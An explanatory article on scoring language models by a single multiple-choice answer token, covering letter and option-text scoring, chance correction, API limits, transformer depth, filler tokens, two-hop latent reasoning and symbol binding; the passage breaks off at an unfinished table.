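# Testing language models by a single multiple-choice letter, without written reasoning

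## How does one token score a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and developers compare these models by their scores on standard tests. Many of these tests are multiple-choice, with one correct answer among four options lettered A to D. Single-token evaluation is a fast way to mark such a test. The tester shows the model the question and its options, looks only at the next piece of text (token) the model would produce, and counts that letter as the answer, so the model has no chance to work through the problem in writing.

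Multiple-choice tests persist partly because they take little computing time. Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*, a German research institute's summary of its own 2025 conference paper, reports on multiple-choice versions of tasks that call for a full written answer (mathematics, code, factual questions, reading comprehension). Across eight models, results on the multiple-choice versions closely tracked results on the full ones, and the tests ran up to 35 times faster on average. Other researchers use single-token tests to find out what a model works out or prefers before it has written anything, and both uses rely on the same short calculation.

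### From the prompt to a letter

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can produce, usually many tens of thousands. A forward pass, which is one run of the network over its input, gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the token is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

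probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

To write a longer text, the software picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again. Repeating this lets a model write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). A direct answer has no generated reasoning before it. Single-token evaluation stops at the first prediction, so it can only measure direct answers.

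The usual prompt comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the 57-subject MMLU benchmark. It opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a named subject. Up to five solved examples follow, each ending in the correct letter, and the prompt ends with the new question, its options and the word "Answer:". The prompt is called few-shot if it includes solved examples and zero-shot if it doesn't. The software then reads the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

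Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest year, with the options A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars and D. Jupiter. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Share among the four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 20.1 | 20.1% | 23.7% |
| B | 4.0 | 54.6 | 54.6% | 64.4% |
| C | 2.0 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| D | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 3.2% |
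| All other tokens together | | 15.2 | 15.2% | |

The four letters together hold 84.8% of the probability. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.848, a step called renormalisation, gives the last column. B has the largest share, and B (Mercury) is correct, so the model earns one point. Neither softmax nor renormalisation changes the ranking of the letters, so a tester who needs only the top letter can compare the raw logits.

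An answer counts as correct only when the correct letter is more probable than the other options, so a model in training may raise that letter's probability for weeks without improving its accuracy. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) therefore also tried two continuous measures: the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options (64.4% here) and its probability over the whole vocabulary (54.6% here). In their comparison, the whole-vocabulary probability gave the more useful signal for small models, while accuracy became competitive for larger ones.

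### When the letters hold little of the probability

The two measures can give very different values for the same letter. Suppose the four letters keep their logits from the table, but the prompt has no solved examples and the model, left alone, would begin a full sentence. The token "The" now has a logit of 8.5, and the exponentials of all tokens other than the letters add up to about 8,394. "The" then has a probability of 58%, while the four letters together have 1% and B alone has 0.64%. The shares among the letters don't change, so B still has 64.4% and the software records a correct answer.

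*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, gives another example, using a biology question. The most likely next token was "Zygote" rather than any of the four letters, but the original MMLU code still marked the model correct because the correct letter ranked above the other three. Solved examples in the prompt make such cases rarer because they show that a bare letter should come next.

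*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple bound on the effect of the missing probability, which is one minus the total probability on the listed answers. If the missing probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, it could not have changed the result, even if all of it belonged to the runner-up under another spelling. In the paper's example, the leading answer has 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, so the remaining 0.10 could lift the runner-up to 0.45 at most. The first version of the planet question meets this condition, with 0.152 missing and a gap of 0.345. The second version does not, with 0.99 missing and a gap of 0.004.

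The bound does not measure whether the answer is right or how well the model knows the subject. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt, the models put substantially more probability on those options, but their accuracy did not always rise. Accuracy fell substantially for OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, two models without instruction training.

Some of the missing probability can be on a different token for the same letter. Most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a "B" at the start of a line and a "B" after a space as two different tokens. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) put a space before every option label so that it is the same token in the list and in the answer. They also warn that when two options are nearly tied, rounding differences from a different batch size or graphics processor can change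 the result.

### Letter scoring, option-text scoring and generation

The procedure described so far, letter scoring, compares the probabilities of the option labels and ignores everything else. Papers and leaderboards often report it under the same benchmark name as two other procedures, which can give quite different scores.

*Option-text scoring*, also known as cloze scoring, usually leaves the list of options out of the prompt. The tester attaches each option's full text to the question in turn ("Answer: Venus", "Answer: Mercury") and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The option with the highest product wins. This method doesn't use labels, but it tends to favor short options because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. For example, a two-token option with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 has a product of 0.05, so it beats a five-token option with probabilities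 of 0.5 each, whose product is 0.031. Averaging the logarithms per token gives −1.50 for the short option and −0.69 for the long one, so the long option wins instead. Other testers divide by the number of characters or bytes rather than tokens.

An option's score depends on its wording as well as its length. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out that a model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many ways of saying the same thing. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may favour a bath but put most of that probability on "Bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little, so "Puddle" can win. They call this surface form competition, and it also occurred when they asked GPT-3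 for the most populous nation in North America. The model chose "USA" over "Canada", but scored "Canada" higher when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". The ratio measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so an option no longer loses merely because its wording is rare. The method is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, was 33.2% by raw probability, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with the PMI ratio. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, length normalisation reached 77.2% and the PMI ratio only 53.5%. No correction is best on every test, and the choice of correction changes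 the score by more than many new models do. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that the PMI ratio generally lowers accuracy for models that benefit from seeing the options in the prompt.

*Reading the first generated token* is stricter than letter scoring. The software has the model generate its most likely token from the whole vocabulary and checks whether it is the correct letter. In the second version of the planet question, the model outputs "The" and scores zero. The two procedures agree whenever one of the letters is the most likely token overall. A later section discusses whether the model would give the same answer in a full written response.

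The right procedure depends on how capable the model is. Gu and colleagues ran letter scoring and option-text scoring on 15 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance by letter but above it by option text. The strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by option text. They also tested OLMo-7B-0424 at different points in its training. Its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens of text, while its option-text scores were already informative before then. A low letter score can therefore mean that the model has not learned to connect options with their labels, a skill called symbol binding, regardless of what it has learned about the subject.

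OLMES therefore runs both procedures and reports the better result. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project that builds multilingual training data and evaluates it by training small models on it, scores option text for the same reason. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, scores base models on length-normalised option text and models that follow instructions on written answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

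These decisions can change which model ranks first. Qian and colleagues trained six Norwegian models on different text collections and scored them under two setups, one with option text and one with letters. At the end of training, the two rankings were largely reversed (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is exact reversal). The setups also differed in normalisation, metric and averaging, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the letters alone.

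### History: GPT-3, MMLU and the 2023 leaderboard

Both scoring methods became standard in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, scored multiple-choice tasks by the likelihood of each full completion, usually normalized by its number of tokens. For three datasets, it instead divided the completion's probability by its probability after a generic "Answer:", an early form of the PMI ratio. MMLU, released a few months later, used letter scoring. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU with solved examples and about 37.7% without them, while the three smaller models stayed near the chance level of 25%.

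In 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, listed Meta's LLaMA models with much lower MMLU scores than Meta had reported in its paper. Hugging Face ran three programs that were all meant to measure MMLU and published the results.

| Model | Original MMLU code (letter scoring) | Stanford's HELM (first generated token) | EleutherAI's Harness, January 2023 (letter plus option text) |
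|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The leaderboard used the Harness, which compared the probabilities of whole strings made of the letter and the text after it. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B under that program but lost by seven or eight points under the other two. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly, but the near agreement of the first two columns suggests that the scoring caused most of the difference. It also suggests that, with five solved examples in the prompt, these models' most likely token was nearly always a letter.

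The Harness's maintainers soon changed their code to match the original. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* later announced a second version of the leaderboard, because models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and several other tests. MMLU scores remained hard to compare even after the code change. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for reporting scores from non-standard prompts.

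Small changes in a prompt's wording can change accuracy by several points. In the lecture slides *Evaluating LLaMA on MCQA*, Musil (2024) scored LLaMA-7B on OpenBookQA by option text with four versions of the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 51.6% to 57.4%. The bare question worked best, and with it the 7B model beat LLaMA-13B, which got 55.4%.

### Correcting for chance

A model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of them right, so 25% means no demonstrated knowledge. The usual correction puts chance at zero and a perfect score at one. With accuracy *a* and *k* options per question:

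corrected score = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, 60% accuracy corrected for guessing is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 46.7%. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU becomes 25.2%. Qian and colleagues use the same formula and set negative results to zero.

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction *p* of the questions and guesses evenly among all *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for *p* gives the corrected score. Real models rarely guess evenly. If a model can rule out two of four options whenever it does not know the answer, its guesses succeed half the time, and an accuracy of 60% means that it knows only 20% of the answers. If it always guesses the same letter, the success of those guesses depends on how often that letter is correct. Because reading the corrected score as the share of known answers assumes even guessing, it is best read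 as a rescaled accuracy, useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

The correction does not remove luck either. Each MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions, and on 100 questions a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. GPT-3's 26% in college chemistry is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, as a score of 30% would be.

### Which current models allow the test

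A single letter shows what a model can do without written reasoning only if the model wrote nothing before it. Reasoning models are trained to write a chain of thought before they answer, so by default they don't meet this condition. The provider may hide the chain, so a model that appears to return only one letter may have reasoned at length first. The tester has to be able to switch the reasoning off, and also needs either the token probabilities or a way to force the first visible token to be an option label.

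Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can read the logits directly and see every token. With a commercial model, the developer's programming interface (API) determines what a tester can see. OpenAI's API has an "effort" setting for the amount of reasoning, and the value "none" switches reasoning off. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept this value. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable available model, do not, and the guide recommends "low" for them instead. It also tells programmers to remove any request for token probabilities unless the effort is "none". A tester can still make Astra reply with one visible letter, but only with reasoning switched on. The older GPT-5.6 also accepts "none", according to the guide's section on previous models.

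An API may not return token probabilities even when its documentation says they are available. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported tests with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they produced, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini still failed. Letter scoring needs the probabilities of all four letters, not just the token produced. Even a list of 20 can miss a letter when the four together hold only 1% of the probability, as in the second version of the planet question.

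Another user there, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported that both models returned an empty list of probabilities when the request fixed the structure of the answer. On such a model, the tester can force a letter or get its probability, but not both at once. Forced letters are enough to compute accuracy, but they do not show whether B was much more probable than the other letters or only slightly more, or whether the model would have produced a letter at all without being forced.

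## What can a model work out before its first answer token?

Without written reasoning, a model has to work out its answer in one forward pass over the prompt, and the network's design limits how much it can do in that pass. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers, one after another. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3 70B has 80. Each model uses the same number of layers for every question, however hard it is.

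### Layers and positions

For each token of the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state at that position. Every layer updates the hidden states in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes logits from the hidden state at the final position, and the tester reads the letter from those logits.

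Within one pass, information moves only to higher layers and later positions. In (17 × 6 − 2) / 4, the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication, and the division needs the result of the subtraction. If an 80-layer model doesn't compute 102 until layer 60, only 20 layers remain for the other two steps. If the model writes "102" in a chain of thought, the new token enters at the first layer, and all 80 layers can work on the next step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that a chain of thought is the only way for a transformer to pass information from later layers back to earlier ones.

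A model does much more than one token's worth of computation before it gives a one-token answer. In an 80-layer model, a 200-token prompt goes through 16,000 layer updates (200 × 80) before the first answer token appears, and the final position can draw on the earlier ones. Much of the work on a question can be complete before the model reaches the word "Answer:". But no chain of dependent steps can pass through more than 80 layers, however long the prompt is, because a longer prompt only adds computation that runs in parallel. Writing out a chain of thought lets the model run more steps in sequence.

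Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this by breaking the network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counting the operations in the longest chain between two points that a person can read, such as the prompt and the next token. They call this count opaque serial depth. For Google's Gemma 3 27B and a text of T tokens, they calculate an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound. It doesn't show that the model uses that depth for anything resembling a step of reasoning, and many of the operations are just additions within a single layer.

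Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Across models with public weights, this measure correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. So if newer open models give better direct answers than older ones, longer chains of internal steps are unlikely to be the main reason.

Other designs can have quite different limits. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and refines it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret the intermediate drafts, and at 1.1 times if somebody can. Stopping such a model at its first visible token would not limit the computation to one pass.

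### More positions without more steps

To separate parallel computation from step-by-step computation, a tester can put meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots feed no intermediate results back into the first layer, but each one adds a position at which every layer can compute. If accuracy rises, the extra parallel computation must have helped.

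Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) with a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model has to say whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 10 and so do the second digits. With twelve strings there are 220 triples to check. No check depends on another, so a network with enough positions can do them all at once.

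Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve strings, models that answered immediately reached 66%, which the paper describes as near-random, even though they trained for five times as long. Models with filler tokens, written as dots, reached 100%. The paper describes how the dots could make this possible. Each dot adds up one pair of strings in one layer, and in the next layer it checks for a third string that completes the pair. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. The longest chain is three or four steps, and the dots process the pairs in parallel.

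The models needed written reasoning in training to learn this. Half of their training examples had a chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair, a method they could also carry out in parallel over the dots. Without those examples, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. Training on written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results failed to transfer to filler in eight of nine runs. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from filler on ordinary questions, and Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were unlikely to gain from it.

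Later and larger models gain from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The prompts included five solved examples that also contained filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One recalled number plus a given number (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | not given |
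| Sum of two recalled numbers (atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Last letter of the name of a state's capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chain of equations stated in the prompt | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences worked less well. The effect isn't universal, since a third model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

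Brauer and colleagues also looked for the intermediate results with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into token probabilities as if it were the final one. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equation chain appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position, while with filler they appeared in the same order of layers but spread over the dots. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation therefore looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like step-by-step reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two recalled numbers wrong, both numbers were usually readable in the hidden states and only the sum was missing.

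In Brauer and colleagues' tests, filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. Filler before the question can't help process it, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a multiple-choice prompt, the options and any closing instructions come after the question, so they may allow some of the same extra computation. If so, two prompts that both permit only one answer token could allow different amounts of computation, although nobody in these studies measured this effect for option lists.

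### Shuffling five objects

Some tasks seem to need many steps in order rather than many computations in parallel. For example, objects 1 to 5 start in boxes A to E, and the model has to follow a list of swaps. "Swap A and B" turns 12345 into 21345, "swap B and C" then gives 23145, and "swap A and E" gives 53142. The answer to "Which object is now in box A?" is 5. Each swap is a permutation, and following the list means composing the permutations in order. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses this task. In the paper's simplest chain of thought, the model writes out the contents of all five boxes after every swap.

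Whether a transformer can do this without writing anything down is a question about circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input length n grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The circuits can use threshold gates, which test whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. As the input grows, these circuits can get wider but not deeper. Similarly, a longer prompt gives a transformer more computation within each layer but no more layers.

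Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that for a prompt of n tokens, each number in the network has at most about log n bits, which is enough to identify any position in the prompt, and that the feed-forward parts need little memory. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to much higher precision. Pfau and colleagues note that the bound still holds when filler tokens are added, even if their number grows as a power of the input length.

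The five-object task belongs to a second class, NC¹, whose circuits have gates with only two inputs but can have depth proportional to log n. Every problem in NC¹ can be expressed as composing permutations of five objects, so the task is as hard as any in the class. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹. If it is strictly smaller, no transformer of fixed depth can follow lists of every length in one pass. Most complexity theorists believe that it is strictly smaller, but nobody has proved it.

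Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with T steps of chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their construction, each step computes one gate and writes its value as a token, which later steps can look up. For the permutation task, a chain about as long as the list is enough, but if the number of steps grows only as log n, the model has the same limit as when it answers directly.

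They also proved a tighter limit for arithmetic closer to that of real hardware, which stores numbers with a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition. A single pass then falls into AC⁰, a smaller class without threshold gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compose these permutations for lists of every length, or even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. This limit doesn't depend on the unproved separation. It remains open whether the TC⁰ bound still holds when precision grows with the input and a floating-point calculation rounds at every step.

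All of these limits are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens to a fixed network as the input grows without end. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short. In the permutation task, for example, a network can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at once, and then combine the results in pairs, instead of following the swaps one at a time. A list of 64 swaps needs six rounds. If each round took two layers, a 32-layer model would have enough depth for a list of 65,536. A question with a handful of steps is far too short for depth alone to make it impossible.

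A model with enough layers to carry out a method may still not learn it in training. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the permutation task, which they learned with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the chance level for picking a number from 1 to 5. Adding numbers modulo 7 is in TC⁰, though it looks just as sequential, and shallow models did it reasonably well without a chain of thought, at least on shorter inputs. The theory doesn't predict whether a particular language model can answer a particular short question without written reasoning, so researchers have to test it.

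### Two-hop questions

The simplest case of dependent steps is a question that needs one unstated fact. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate answer, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. A model that does both hops without writing "Stevie Wonder" is using latent reasoning.

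Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two hops inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they converted the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into token probabilities. They then compared the probability of the singer's name, Stevie Wonder, with its probability after a different description, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". The name was more probable after the right description in about 70% of cases. For the second hop, they altered the hidden state to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's completion closer to the one it gave when the prompt named him directly.

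Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. These percentages count changes in the expected direction, not correct answers, so random changes would give 50% for each hop. The two effects coincided about as often as they would if they were unrelated, since 70% of 60% is 42%. The rates varied widely between types of question, and for up to 23% of the types both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models showed the first hop more often, but the second hop hardly improved with size.

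A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name next to "United States" many times, or it may guess the United States because it is a common answer. The paper therefore excludes questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. This makes a correct answer much better evidence that the model combined two facts, though the strength of that evidence depends on how well the researchers can reconstruct that text.

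Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, filtered 82,020 questions differently. They removed part of each question and discarded the question for any model that still answered correctly. For example, one full question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" doesn't need the performer to answer it. This filter left about 70,000 to 74,000 questions for each of the six models.

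They mainly studied failures, selecting questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. To identify the entity a hidden state represented, they copied the state into a second prompt that led the model to describe that entity. The bridge entity was readable at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. It usually appeared in early layers. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Four of the six models showed this delay, while in the other two, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the final answer was wrong.

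A late first hop can be a problem because the knowledge for the second hop may be in layers that the computation has already passed. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the pass continue, so that the model ran through some of its layers again. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. The researchers had to know the answer to pick those layers, so one couldn't expect to fix that many failures in practice. Still, the model could often answer without any new knowledge once the bridge entity was available in an earlier layer.

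Researchers still dispute how general this order of events is. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models use one group of layers for each hop, and looks for other mechanisms that could explain why models fail on a question when they can answer each of its parts.

Filters can't rule out every shortcut, so *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts that could not have appeared in the original training text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on these facts. The models could combine two invented facts with a chain of thought, but not without one. They sometimes succeeded without written reasoning when one fact was invented and the other was real. One possible explanation, based on Biran and colleagues' account, is that a real fact appears many times during training and may be available in more layers than a fact learned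 in a brief fine-tuning run.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry. Models reliably answered new combinations when two-hop training had covered that kind of second hop, and failed when it had not, even if they knew both facts. As a remedy, the paper proposes a looped network, which runs the hidden states through the same layers more than once. This gives the model another chance to use knowledge from the earlier layers for the second hop, much as copying the hidden state back did for Biran and colleagues.

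Recent tests have had mixed results. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts that contained all the facts they needed: the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, which of the first three was born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of one of the second three. They had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens, but none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Changing the network design and the wording did not solve the problem. The researchers saw only the first signs of the ability at the largest scale they tried.

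Larger models do better on other two-hop tasks. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Gemma-2-27B had to complete a pair of items connected by an unstated bridge entity. It reached high accuracy with 20 example pairs in the prompt, and its hidden states suggested that it inferred the bridge first. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, both far larger than the models in *Physics of Language Models*, on two-hop questions such as the last letter of a capital. Without filler, the models answered 61% and 69% correctly. The researchers also cite Ryan Greenblatt's three-hop tests, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% when answering directly and 34% with 300 counting tokens.

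The tasks differ too much to give a single success rate for two-hop reasoning. Scale, training, solved examples and the type of fact all seem to matter, so a result from LLaMA-2 or an 8-billion-parameter research model may not hold for a current large model. A model that misses a two-hop question in a single-token evaluation may still be able to supply both facts, which a tester can check by asking for each separately.

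### Answering by choosing a language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) built a benchmark for latent reasoning that doesn't use option letters in *Beyond Chains of Thought*. Each item contains two conditions and an unrelated task. One item tells the model to respond to the task in another language, such as German, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if 2 + 5 is greater. The model has to make the comparison before it starts responding, because its choice of language shows which sum it judged greater.

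The benchmark has 250 items in each of eight areas, including arithmetic, cause and effect, moral judgement and spatial reasoning. Each item appears twice, with its two conditions in either order, which makes 4,000 in total. The correct response is always in one of eight non-English languages. Hagendorff and Fabi tested 18 models without reasoning training, told them to add no commentary and identified the language from at most ten tokens of output. This is slightly looser than a single-token test, because a response can open with a name or number that fits either language.

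GPT-4.5 scored highest, at about 75%, followed by Grok-2 at 67.2% and Llama 3.1 405B at 65.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7% and Llama 4 Scout 11.5%. A model that picked one of the two languages at random would get half the items right, so scores far below 50% show a strong bias towards English. A low score can therefore mean that the model couldn't work out the condition, or that it worked it out and answered in English anyway.

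Because English is never correct in the original benchmark, a model could score 100% by always using the other language named in the prompt. Hagendorff and Fabi checked for this shortcut with 800 reversed items in which English was always correct. The models averaged 86.5% on these items, and they concluded that shortcuts were unlikely to be a major factor in the original benchmark.

That average can't support the conclusion by itself, because the reversed test rewards the models' usual habit of answering an English prompt in English. These are the scores that four simple strategies would get:

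| Strategy | Original benchmark | Reversed control |
|---|---|---|
| Always reply in English | 0% | 100% |
| Always reply in the other language | 100% | 0% |
| Pick one of the two at random | 50% | 50% |
| Work out every condition and follow it | 100% | 100% |

A high score on one test can come from a fixed habit, but high scores on both cannot. Suppose a model works out a fraction *k* of the items and, on the rest, replies in the other language with a fixed probability *f*. Its original score is k + (1 − k)f and its reversed score is k + (1 − k)(1 − f). Adding the two removes *f* and gives

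k = original score + reversed score − 1

If GPT-4.5 had scored exactly the average of 86.5% on the reversed items, *k* would be about 61%. For Llama 4 Scout, *k* could not exceed 11.5% even with a perfect score on the reversed items. The control is therefore informative for models that also did well on the original benchmark but almost uninformative for those that did badly, and an average over all 18 models mixes the two groups.

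Even a high *k* rules out only habits that ignore the item's content. In one moral item, the model has to decide whether people would judge Lisa generous or selfish for giving her belongings to charity. A model can pick the right condition just by associating "charity" with "generous", whichever language is paired with that condition, so it would pass both the original and the reversed test. Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell when a model switches to such heuristics.

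They also ran 500 addition items with increasingly large numbers, assuming that a model that really calculates would do worse on larger ones. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and lost only 5.9% as the numbers grew. GPT-4o mini, which had scored just 39.9% on the main benchmark, averaged 85.8% and lost 9.9%, and the authors suspect it used a shortcut. Each item told the model to reply in English if a stated sum was correct and in another language otherwise, and every stated sum was wrong by roughly 20%. A model could therefore get full marks by estimating the sum or by never replying in English. Including some correct sums would have exposed a model that never replied in English, and stating sums that were wrong by only one or two would have made it much harder to succeed by estimating.

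## How does the model get from the right option to the right letter?

A model has two tasks in a lettered test. In the planet question, it has to work out that Mercury has the shortest year and then output B, Mercury's label in this list. If it outputs A, it may have picked Venus, or it may have picked Mercury and attached the wrong letter, but the score is the same either way. Option-text scoring requires only the first task, which is one reason the two procedures can give such different results.

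### Symbol binding

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) coined the term "symbol binding" for linking an option to its letter. One of their questions had the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", in that order, and GPT-3 gave A the highest probability. When they reversed the order, GPT-3 still chose A, which was now French beans. A model that had picked pizza and linked it to its letter would have switched to C.

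To measure this ability, they show a model the same question with its options in every possible order, while the labels stay in place. Four options allow 24 orders. For each order, they note which option the model's letter stands for. The score, called proportion of plurality agreement, is the share of orders in which the model chooses its most frequent option. If it chooses Mercury in 18 of the 24 orders, its agreement on that question is 75%. A model that chose Venus all 24 times would score 100%, because the score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

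A model that always outputs A scores exactly 25%, since each option is labelled A in six of the 24 orders. This is the lowest possible score, although Robinson and colleagues describe it as the random baseline. A model that picked an option at random each time would average about 35%, because one option would come up more often than the others by chance.

On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 and two other models scored close to 25%, as a model stuck on one letter would. GPT-3 did better, and two models built from it scored about twice as high as GPT-3. These were Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on computer code, and the largest InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, with five solved examples in the prompt, followed the same pattern:

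| Model | Option-text scoring (best of three normalisations) | Letter scoring |
|---|---|---|
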